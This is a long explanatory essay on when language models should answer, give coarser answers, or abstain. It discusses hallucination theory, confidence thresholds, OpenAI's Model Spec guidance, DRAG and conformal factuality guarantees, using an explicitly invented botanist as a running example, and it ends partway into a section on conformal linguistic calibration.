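# How the specificity of a question should affect whether a language model answers, guesses or abstains

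## What makes a question specific, and what a model can do when unsure

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often get a fact only roughly right. When a user asks for someone's date of birth, a model may give a full date with the right year but the wrong day. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) report asking ChatGPT in December 2023 when Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so only the year was right each time. Researchers usually call such an answer a hallucination. A narrower term is fabrication, which means a specific false or unsupported claim stated as fact.

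The model could instead have given only the year, declined to answer, or offered one of the dates with a warning. People disagree about which is best. The choice depends partly on the question, since someone who asks when a man was born is asking for less detail than someone who asks for the day.

Suppose a user asks a model what day Ines Halloran was born. Halloran is an invented botanist, and the probabilities here are invented too. The model's best guess is 14 March 1931, but it assigns that date a probability of only 0.15, so the guess is probably wrong. It assigns 0.30 to March 1931, 0.90 to the year 1931 and 0.98 to the 1930s.

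### Broad, narrow and pinpoint questions

The grain of a question or an answer is its level of precision. A date can be given as a day, month, year or decade, and a place as a city, region or country. A broad question, such as "Tell me about her life", leaves the answerer to choose which of many claims to make and how precise to be. A narrow question, such as "When was she born?", is about one attribute but can be answered correctly at several grains. A pinpoint question, such as "On what day was she born?", requires an answer at the finest grain.

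These are working labels, because the literature has no standard terms. Yona and colleagues use "granularity". Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use "specificity" and call a coarser version of a claim an "abstraction". Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, use both "granularity" and "specificity", with different meanings. In their usage, adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" makes the sentence more specific but leaves its granularity unchanged, because the addition doesn't describe the skateboarder or the competition in finer detail.

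Even a narrow question can be answered at different levels of specificity. Yona and colleagues point out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born. When a question asks for an exact detail, a less specific answer can still be relevant. "In 1931, but I don't know the day" gives the user who asked about Halloran relevant information, though less than they requested. Parts of a single sentence can also differ in specificity. Ellinger and colleagues score text on a percentile scale where lower numbers mean more specific text, and "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing the city with the United States raises the score to 55, and also replacing Tony Hawk with "a sportsman" raises it to 82.

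### Rarity, missing information and length

A question's grain, meaning how precise an answer it asks for, is separate from how obscure its subject is, though people often confuse the two. "On what day did the Titanic sink?" asks for a precise answer that any current model can give, while a model may have no hope of naming even the century in which a forgotten village poet lived. Obscurity does seem to matter in its own right. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of fabrication over several turns of conversation, found a lower rate in Python than in the other programming languages it covered, which fits the idea that models fabricate more about niche subjects. Obscurity and grain also interact. Yona and colleagues found that accuracy on rare subjects stayed high once they let models answer coarsely, and they infer that models know less detail about such subjects rather than nothing at all. The inference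 is reasonable but not certain, since a coarse answer is also easier to get right by luck or from a clue such as the nationality of a surname.

A question can also leave out information needed to determine what the user is asking. If two botanists share the name Halloran, "When was Halloran born?" is underspecified, and even perfect knowledge of both women would not determine which date the model should give. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on when models should decline to answer, therefore separates ambiguous or incomplete questions from gaps in the model's knowledge.

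The word "specificity" causes confusion here. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) found that "lack of specificity" in a question goes with a higher risk of hallucination. The phrase there refers to underspecification, and a question can be well specified at any grain, so the finding doesn't contradict the claim that specific questions invite fabrication. Some study designs also vary several things together. The lead hypothesis of *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) is that models err more on underspecified niche questions than on clear general ones, by at least 15 percentage points. Such a gap alone would not show whether the obscurity or the missing information caused the extra errors, and it would not measure the effect of grain.

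Answer length can also be confused with specificity. Goren and colleagues break long answers into atomic claims, which each carry a single piece of information. For example, the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24 ..." contains a nationality, a profession and a date, and a model may be sure of some of these but not others. An answer with more claims has more chances to go wrong, even if every claim is easy. If a biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%, though the expected error rate per claim is only 5%. A broad question may therefore draw more fabrications in total than a pinpoint question but fewer per claim, so it has to be clear which of these measures is used to compare them.

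### Why a coarser claim is safer

Halloran's probabilities rise from day to decade, and they could not do otherwise. If one claim implies another, the implied claim is at least as probable as the claim that implies it. Anyone born on 14 March 1931 was born in March 1931, and anyone born in March 1931 was born in 1931, so

P(14 March 1931) ≤ P(March 1931) ≤ P(1931) ≤ P(1930s).

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the extension rule and regard it as the most basic qualitative law of probability. The rule holds because the coarser claim covers every possibility that the finer one covers, and usually more. In Halloran's case, the other days of March 1931 have a total probability of 0.15, the other eleven months of 1931 have 0.60, the other years of the 1930s have 0.08, and everything outside the decade has 0.02. Each step to a coarser claim adds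 one of these amounts, and the step from month to year adds by far the most.

The rule that a vaguer claim is at least as likely to be true applies only when the more specific claim implies it. "Born in the 1940s" is vaguer than "born on 14 March 1931", but the date doesn't imply it, and its probability is at most 0.02. The rule also requires claims that are definitely true or false, so "around 1931" can't be ranked by specificity until someone decides which years it covers. Finally, the rule concerns only whether an answer is true, not whether it suits the user's purpose in asking for the date.

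A claim can't be more probable than a less specific claim it implies, but people's judgments often break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked other students the same about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, yet the median estimates were 13.4 for the first and 4.7 for the second, because "ing" words came to mind more easily. A language model's reported probabilities may also break the rule. Goren and colleagues include it in their prompt, instructing the model to score anything the original claim implies at least as high as the claim itself when it rates a claim and then less specific versions of it.

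### Confidence and calibration

The numbers attached to Halloran's birth are confidences, meaning the probabilities that a model assigns, or that a researcher can show it assigns, to an answer being correct. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 15 in every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.15 are correct. Checking this requires a large set of answers, not a single date. A calibrated model can still be ignorant. If a model had no information about anyone's birthday and assigned a probability of 1 in 365 to each day of the year, it would be calibrated but useless for answering questions about birthdays.

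Even a calibrated model can fabricate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that models tend towards a form of calibration after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. Given the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", such a model may continue with a date whether or not its training text contained the right one. When the model is uncertain, it spreads probability over many dates, but the reader sees only the one it produces.

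Researchers estimate a model's confidence in several ways. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. One method combines the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into a score for the whole answer. This takes little computation, but the score partly reflects wording. For example, "14 March 1931" and "March 14, 1931" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them.

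Another method is to put the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and check how much the answers agree. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) draws 20 responses per question for part of its training data. It illustrates the idea with birth dates for Einstein that disagree on the day and month but all fall in 1879. If the model gave dates for Halloran in proportion to its confidence in them, about 18 of 20 responses would fall in 1931, including about 6 in March, of which about 3 would be 14 March. Agreement therefore shows how specific the model's knowledge is, but this method requires generating 20 answers to obtain one.

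A researcher can also ask the model how confident it is. Goren and colleagues have it write a sentence or so of reasoning about each claim and then a number from 0 to 100. This requires no access to the model's inner workings, but the model generates the number as text, so it can be as wrong as the claim itself. All of these methods measure something about the model rather than whether its claim is true. Ellinger and Groh stress that a model can repeat a false association from its training both consistently and confidently.

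### The possible responses

A model that is unsure of Halloran's birthday has roughly six options.

| Response | What the model might write | Probability that the stated date is true |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 14 March 1931 | 0.15 |
| Marked guess | Possibly 14 March 1931, but I'm not sure | 0.15 |
| Coarser answer | In 1931 | 0.90 |
| Abstention | I don't know | No date stated |
| Clarifying question | Do you need the day, or is the year enough? | No date stated yet |
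| Looking it up | Whatever date a search turns up | Depends on the source |

A guess is an answer the model gives despite low confidence, so the unmarked "14 March 1931" is also a guess, though the user can't tell. Marking it helps, but Ellinger and Groh note that "probably" before a full date doesn't show whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. In back-off, the model replaces an uncertain precise answer with a coarser one that is more likely to be true, such as the year instead of the full date. Clarifying questions are best suited to underspecified requests. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each invented a different answer, whereas a careful human assistant would have asked for context or admitted not knowing.

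The boundaries between these options are not firm. Wen and colleagues define abstention as refusing to answer, but they also describe a spectrum of abstention that includes expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. It has no separate category for answers that are less specific than the question requires, such as "1931" when someone wanted the exact date.

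There are three views about which response is best. Kalai and colleagues come closest to holding that a model should answer as asked or abstain, depending on its confidence and the penalty for a wrong answer. Yona and colleagues, Goren and colleagues, and Ellinger and Groh favour a less precise answer, but one as specific as the model's knowledge supports. The third view is that the model should give the exact answer and say how sure it is, so that the user can decide whether to rely on an answer with, say, a 15% chance of being right.

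If a reliable page gives Halloran's birthday, a model that can look it up doesn't need to guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues count retrieval and tool use among the effective remedies for hallucination, but they expect some questions to stay unanswerable, such as those about unlisted birthdays. OpenAI adds ambiguous questions and the limited reasoning of small models to the causes. The available records also limit how specific an answer can be. Ellinger and Groh collected facts about 1,640 people from Wikipedia's list of its most important biographies, and could establish the city of birth for only 1,264 of them. For some figures from antiquity, Wikidata, the public database they used, gives only a year or a century of birth. If no record of Halloran's birthday survives, "1931" may be the best answer anyone can give, even with a search engine.

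## The view that a model should answer as asked or abstain

On this view, a model asked "On what day was Halloran born?" should either give the date, if it is confident enough, or say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in a paper posted as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.) They explain mathematically why training leads a model to invent exact details and then propose a rule for when it should answer.

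### Why models invent one-off facts

Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to text that people wrote. Much of that text follows patterns. A model that has processed millions of correctly spelled sentences can spell the words in a new one because the same words and rules recur. Birthdays have no such pattern. Knowing the birthdays of ten thousand other botanists doesn't help a model predict Halloran's, so if the training text never mentions hers, even a better model can't work it out, though it may still produce a date.

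Kalai and colleagues show that a model will fabricate even if its training text contains no errors. Mistakes in the text can add to the problem.

### From checking statements to generating them

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues compare a language model, which has to generate valid statements, with a checker, which only has to label a given statement as valid or not. They call the checker's task the "is-it-valid" problem. They show how to turn any language model into a checker, and they prove that a calibrated model that rarely generates errors makes a good one. So where no good checker is possible, a calibrated model must generate many errors.

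Take a finite set of plausible statements, and let V be the valid ones and E the errors. The training text contains only statements from V. To test a checker, toss a coin for each item. On heads, draw a statement from the training distribution, and on tails, pick one of the errors at random, each with equal probability. The language model serves as the checker through the probability it assigns to each statement. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The theorem is then

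generative error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The generative error rate is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes freely. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the checker mislabels.

The factor of 2 comes from the coin toss. If the checker accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the coin lands tails half the time. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate.

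Now suppose the checker rejects some valid statements, and these make up 30% of the training text and so 15% of the test. If the model places the same total probability below the cutoff as the training text does, then 30% of its output also comes from there. Little of that output can be valid, because each valid statement below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and together they have at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

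The term |V|/|E| is tiny when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. A question about someone's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Even if "I don't know" counts as a second valid response, the term is only 2/364, or about 0.5%.

The other correction, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total probability of the same statements in the training text. Kalai and colleagues treat a small δ as a weak form of calibration, which differs from the calibration of answers because it does not compare confidence with accuracy. They expect pretraining to keep δ small, because scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down by the same factor would improve the predictions of a model with a large δ, and training should find such a simple improvement.

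The bound can be very tight, as with a birthday that never appears in the training text. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, giving each 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the checker rejects every date. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, which gives a misclassification rate of one half, and δ is zero because no date is above the cutoff. Since the true date is the only valid response, the theorem puts the generative error rate at 1 − 1/364 or higher, about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

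### The singleton rate

To estimate how often a model will face such questions, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They call a question a singleton if the data answer it exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. For arbitrary facts, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

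generative error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has.

In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. That figure leaves out the formula's corrections, which matter when there is little training data. With δ at zero, the full formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million.

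The 20% is also a share of mentions rather than people. If 1,000 statements of birthdays mention 200 people once each and another 100 people eight times each, the singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, although two thirds of the people are singletons. The theorem assumes that later questions follow the same distribution as the training examples, so celebrities come up often. A test only about obscure people could produce a far higher error rate.

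In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorizes every fact in its training data, including the singletons (facts that appear only once), and guesses at random about the rest. Its error rate is still close to the singleton rate, so the proof doesn't depend on models failing on singletons. Singletons matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from the data. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample leaves out. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only ones of their species caught, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is roughly 20%.

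The rest of the proof uses the fact that the model has never seen the answers to the missing questions, so its output can't depend on them. The true answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. By then the checker's labels are fixed, so on these questions they can be no more accurate than a coin toss. Doubling this misclassification rate of one half gives an error on practically every missing fact.

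Adding many honest "I don't know" statements to the training text doesn't solve this, because Kalai and colleagues' result holds even when such statements are included. Suppose that writers who raise a certain person's birthday give the date 60% of the time and admit ignorance 40% of the time. If the date never appears in the model's training data, a calibrated model will abstain 40% of the time and invent a date the other 60%. It has learned how often people abstain, but not how to identify the facts it lacks.

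Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is about zero and the theorem sets no minimum on errors. That doesn't guarantee accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals wrong.

"What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" has one exact answer, just as a question about a birthday does, but the two differ in how often the training text repeats the answer. Precision matters indirectly, because texts tend to repeat coarse facts more often than fine ones. A library catalogue, a herbarium label and an encyclopaedia entry might all give Halloran's year of birth, while only one obituary gives the day.

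Experiments support the predicted link. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations in which they varied the singleton rate, the share of facts that appeared only once. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with it. They also deliberately miscalibrated their models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and the effect was largest where one-off facts were most common. Both results fit the theory, though the simulations were far simpler than the training of a commercial chatbot.

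### What the theorems assume

The singleton result covers only facts with no pattern. Kalai and colleagues assume that chance picks each correct answer independently of the others, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that the training text is free of errors. They also assume that training and later questions match, which they call unrealistic. Relaxing most of these conditions should increase errors, as they point out, so the simplifications do little to weaken a lower bound. The assumption of no pattern does limit the result, because a model can do better than the theorem allows for arbitrary facts if a surname or a career gives some clue to the answer.

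The theorems assume calibration, which later training can remove. A program that responds "I don't know" to everything never makes a factual error, but it is poorly calibrated (its δ is large). Kalai and colleagues accept that a finished model that doesn't hallucinate should also be poorly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain. The theorems therefore explain where the tendency to fabricate comes from, but they don't predict how often a finished chatbot will do it.

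References to publications don't fit the singleton account, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A paper's title and date may appear on the author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but rarity can't be the whole explanation for fabricated details.

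Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models could be the cause here, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The theorem about checkers covers this case too, because a model that can't represent a distinction can't check it either. Their example is the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". It must therefore be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

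This makes the theory broad but harder to test. The theory explains a high error rate on rare facts by a lack of data and a high error rate on common facts by a poor model, so for any new kind of question, someone has to find out separately which explanation applies.

### When a model should answer

A model that can abstain needs a rule for when to do so. Kalai and colleagues start from the classic approach of penalising errors, for which they cite C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Chow wrote about recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it, but the reasoning also applies to answering questions.

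Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error scores −L, where L is the penalty. If the model's confidence in its best answer is c, the expected score from giving that answer is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−L) = c − L(1 − c).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means that c(1 + L) > L, or

c > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making. When an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains (L = 1), the threshold is 0.5. A penalty of 3 raises it to 0.75, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 0.9. The same threshold results from giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because the incentive is easier to see. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess is worthwhile only if it is more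 than 75% likely to be right.

For Halloran, the table gives the expected score from answering each question. Abstaining always scores 0, so the model should answer any question with a positive expected score.

| Question | Best answer | Confidence | t = 0.5 (L = 1) | t = 0.75 (L = 3) | t = 0.9 (L = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which day? | 14 March 1931 | 0.15 | −0.70 | −2.40 | −7.50 |
| Which year? | 1931 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
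| Which decade? | The 1930s | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

At these thresholds, the model should always give the decade and never the day. It should give the year at the two lower thresholds. At 0.9, its confidence in the year equals the threshold, so answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Guessing the day would raise the expected score only if the penalty were below about 0.18, as in a quiz that deducts almost nothing for wrong answers.

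The formula has no term for the question's specificity. Asking for the day instead of the year changes the response only because it lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.15. A model that is 99% sure of the day the Titanic sank should give it even at a threshold of 0.9, and a model that is 40% sure which century a forgotten poet lived in should abstain at a threshold of 0.5.

The threshold depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an elevator's weight limit does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym, and that overstating the limit on the elevator's sign is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. The same question can therefore call for different thresholds. Someone who wants Halloran's birthday for a pub quiz may welcome a guess that someone engraving a memorial would not. A request for an exact date may suggest that the stakes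 are high, since people often need the day for a form or an official record. But it would do so by raising L, and the precision of the question would add nothing if the stakes were already known.

The rule depends on accurate confidence estimates. If a model reports 0.95 for answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer when it should abstain, and Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models answered too readily under heavy penalties. The rule also requires a known penalty, which users seldom state. Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in test questions as an open rubric, since most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and so set the threshold at zero.

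Kalai and colleagues also give a reason for withholding a doubtful answer instead of attaching a warning to it. A model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would have no calibration error, yet everything it stated would be false. They think it may often be better not to show users such answers, particularly users who ignore warnings. For example, someone could copy a 15% guess at Halloran's birthday into their notes as a plain date, leaving out the "possibly".

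### OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

AI companies face the same choice when they decide how their products should behave. OpenAI publishes its intentions in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranked five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues cite a shorter version from the December 2025 edition, which ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it gives the order of the outcomes but not how far apart they are. Any penalty above zero produces the same order, so a model with L = 0.1 that guesses at Halloran's birthday and a model with L = 9 that doesn't would both be following the ranking.

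The 2025 edition offers some help with the distances. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should communicate uncertainty when doing so would or should influence what the user does. The model should consider how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do, which correspond to c and L in Chow's rule. But OpenAI gave no numbers for either, and it asked models not to express their uncertainty in percentages unless a user or developer requests them.

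On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a rewritten edition of the document, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what a model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. That judgement applies to the document as a whole, so the exact five-step ranking is best treated as OpenAI's stated position in 2025.

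### Partial knowledge

The main objection to answering as asked or abstaining is that it withholds information the model could give. At a threshold of 0.75, a model asked for Halloran's day of birth should respond "I don't know", even though its confidence in the year is 90%. A user who sees only that response may conclude that the model has no information about her birth, and may give up or waste time searching the wrong decade.

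Chow's rule doesn't require this. If the model could get full credit for any true claim about Halloran's birth, "1931" would comfortably pass the 0.75 threshold. The loss comes from the list of permitted responses. In the singleton theorem, the only valid responses to a question are the one correct answer and an abstention, and the scoring rule has no category for partial answers either. Kalai and colleagues describe their division into correct answers, errors and abstentions as deliberately simple. They also criticise ordinary right-or-wrong grading for giving no credit to answers that leave out dubious details, so they aren't committed to the view that partial answers are worthless.

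OpenAI's 2025 guidance conflicts with strict abstention on numerical questions. Models should round uncertain quantities, use words such as "about", or give a range, according to the guidance. When a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100–150" are both acceptable, while "127" breaks the guideline. A model that abstained would deprive the user of a good estimate.

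The best reply is that some pinpoint questions have no useful coarser answer. The same edition of the Model Spec gives an example. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text, for instance to check that a file hasn't changed. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can have memorised it and should give it. But for the hash of "gremlin", OpenAI wants the model to admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that calculates hashes. It counts a wrong hash as a violation even when the model introduces it with "I believe". The model could say that the hash consists of 32 digits and letters, which is certainly true, but that would be no use to anyone who needed the hash.

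Dates can work the same way. Someone filling in a form that requires Halloran's full date of birth can't complete it with "1931", and someone who asks "On what day in 1931 was she born?" already knows the year. In both cases, "I don't know the day" is as useful to the user as "1931".

How widely this reply applies depends on what the user needs. A biographer who asks for the exact day someone was born may still find the year useful, and would lose that information if the model abstained. If the user asks only "When was she born?", the conflict hardly arises, because "1931" answers the question as asked.

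## The view that a model should answer less precisely

On this view, a model should give the most precise answer it can support. If a user asks when Halloran was born, and the model is 90% sure of the year but only 15% sure of the day, it should answer "1931". It should abstain only when it has no useful answer at any level of precision.

Proponents argue that uncertainty is rarely all or nothing. Yona and colleagues point out that people adjust their answers to what they know. A parent gives a child's full date of birth, a fan may give only the year or decade of a celebrity's birth, and someone who has never heard of the celebrity says they don't know.

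The view can use the same confidence threshold as Chow's rule. The model starts with its best answer at the finest grain and moves to coarser ones until it reaches the threshold. If a user asks "On what day was Halloran born?", the two policies give these responses:

| Confidence required | Answer as asked or abstain | Finest supported answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 14 March 1931 | 14 March 1931 |
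| 0.25 | I don't know | In March 1931 |
| 0.75 | I don't know | In 1931 |
| 0.95 | I don't know | In the 1930s |

The policies produce the same response whenever the model is sure enough of the exact answer, so allowing less precise answers does no harm on questions the model can answer well.

### Where the idea came from

The idea comes from computer vision. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) deals with programs that label photographs. At the time, the best program for sorting images into 10,000 categories was right only 16.7% of the time. The paper arranges the categories in a tree, in which a kangaroo is also a mammal, an animal and a living thing, and counts a label as correct if it is the true category or anything above it. A program could always be right by labelling everything an "entity", but that would be useless, so the goal is to give as much information as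 possible while meeting a chosen level of accuracy.

Their algorithm gets the probability of a broad category by adding up the probabilities of the specific categories within it. It also gives each category v a reward, measured in bits of information:

r(v) = log₂(number of specific categories in the tree) − log₂(number of specific categories within v).

"Entity" has a reward of zero because it rules nothing out. The algorithm picks the label with the highest value of (r(v) + λ) × p(v), where r(v) is the label's reward, p(v) is its probability, and λ is a bonus for being right at any level. A larger λ favours safer labels, and the algorithm searches for the λ that gives the required accuracy.

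The same calculation works for Halloran if the specific categories are the 36,525 days of the twentieth century. A correct day is worth 15.2 bits, a month 10.2, a year 6.6 and a decade 3.3. Multiplying by the model's confidence gives expected values of 2.3 bits for 14 March 1931, 3.1 for March 1931, 6.0 for 1931 and 3.3 for the 1930s. The year has the highest expected value even with λ at zero, and the decade overtakes it only when λ passes about 34. But with λ at zero, the model would give the exact date as soon as its confidence in it passed about 39%, and most of those dates could be wrong, so a user who needs reliable answers needs a larger λ.

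In a test with 1,000 specific categories, Deng and colleagues required their program to label images with 90% accuracy. It gave a specific label to 28% of the images, a broader one to 55%, and "entity" to 17%. When they set no accuracy target, the program was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for an ordinary classifier, and gave slightly more correct information overall. It labelled one photograph "dog" that the ordinary classifier had mislabelled as a golden retriever.

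Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024) later compared this approach directly with abstention in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*. They describe a hypothetical brain scan for which a model gives a probability of 0.33 to each of three kinds of malignant tumour. A model that must name the exact kind or abstain would reject the scan at any threshold above 0.33, even though it gives a 0.99 probability that the tumour is malignant. Their "climbing" rule starts at the most likely specific label and moves up the tree to broader labels until the probability is high enough. For one image classifier, the rule cut the error rate from 13% to 4% while keeping 80% of the information.

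Raising the threshold can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, because it only moves the label further up the tree.

### DRAG

An image classifier gives a probability for every category, but a language model produces text, so it has no ready-made hierarchy from which to choose a broader answer. Yona and colleagues got around this by comparing several answers to the same question. They suspected that some errors arise because models keep to a familiar format even when this makes the answer less accurate. For example, ChatGPT's answers about Mark Bils were all full dates, but they agreed only on the year.

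Their method, called Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question N times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Give the answers to a language model, with instructions to return the most specific answer consistent with all of them.
3. If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, return "IDK", for "I don't know".

The three dates for Bils become "1958". In an example from the instructions, the sampled birthplaces are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, and the right output is "Germany". A majority vote would have returned "Hamburg". The combined answer can also be right when no sample is exact. The actress Leslie Ash was born in Clapham, a district of London. The model sampled Manchester, Edmonton and London, and DRAG combined them into "England".

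The number of samples affects how coarse the answer is. Suppose the model samples each date for Halloran in proportion to its confidence in it. With three samples, the chance that all of them fall in 1931 is 0.9³, or about 73%. With 20 samples, it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a model that followed the instructions strictly would usually answer "the 1930s" or something vaguer, although it is 90% sure of the year. The number of samples acts as a hidden confidence threshold, and Yona and colleagues note that more samples favour accuracy over informativeness. A rule that required only 16 of the 20 samples to agree would return "1931" about 96% of the time.

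To test DRAG, Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. They took an existing set of questions about people, places and works, and had a language model write coarser answers using short descriptions from Wikidata. For the question of where the actress Fiona Lewis was born, the set accepts Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. It is meant to leave out trivial answers, such as "Earth", that anyone could give without knowing the subject. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the added answers were true, but 6% of the examples included a trivial answer and 9% had an answer at the wrong level of detail.

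The models were two versions of Google's PaLM 2, from 2023. DRAG's accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points higher on average when coarser correct answers counted than when only the exact answer did, and the difference was larger for rare subjects. For ordinary answers, the difference was only about 5 points. These figures compare two ways of marking the same answers, so they show how often the answers were correct but coarse, not how much better DRAG is than other methods.

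PaLM 2-M, the smaller of the two models, gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions when it answered in the ordinary way. When its instructions allowed it to answer "IDK", errors fell to 37%, but it abstained on 20% of the questions. With DRAG, which backs off to coarser answers, errors fell to 35% and it abstained on only 7%. About 20% of DRAG's responses were correct but coarse, compared with about 5% of the ordinary answers. Backing off therefore avoided about as many errors as abstaining did, and it gave users partial information in many cases where they would otherwise have got none. The share of exact correct answers fell slightly, from 43% to 38%.

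DRAG still gave a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions. It can't detect an error that all the samples share. PaLM 2 is also far behind current models, and Ellinger and Groh got mixed results when they tested DRAG on four newer ones.

### Putting a guarantee on vaguer answers

DRAG does not guarantee how often its answers will be right. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses questions with known answers to set a safety margin, can provide such a guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how to apply it to statements in ordinary language. The paper treats each answer as standing for all the more specific statements that would make it true. For example, "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct because the statements it covers include the full truth, that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville,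 Kentucky.

The margin is calculated from n test questions. For each one, the researcher prepares a series of increasingly vague answers, ending with one that makes no claim, and records how far the model has to back off before its answer becomes true and stays true. The researcher then sorts these distances from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the user will accept. With 99 questions and an accepted error rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest distance. If the model backs off that far on a new question, its answer has at least a 90% chance of being true. The new question's distance is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th.

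This argument assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the test questions, meaning roughly that it comes from the same mixture. A margin set with questions about film stars may not hold for botanists. The guarantee is also an average over questions, as Mohri and Hashimoto make clear. Suppose 80% of questions are about celebrities, and the model answers all of those correctly but only half of the rest. Its overall accuracy is the guaranteed 90%, but someone who asks about Halloran has only a 50% chance of a true answer.

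Mohri and Hashimoto's system makes long answers less specific by deleting doubtful claims. That doesn't help when the answer is a single claim, because deleting it leaves nothing. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) instead rewrites the claim to make it vaguer.

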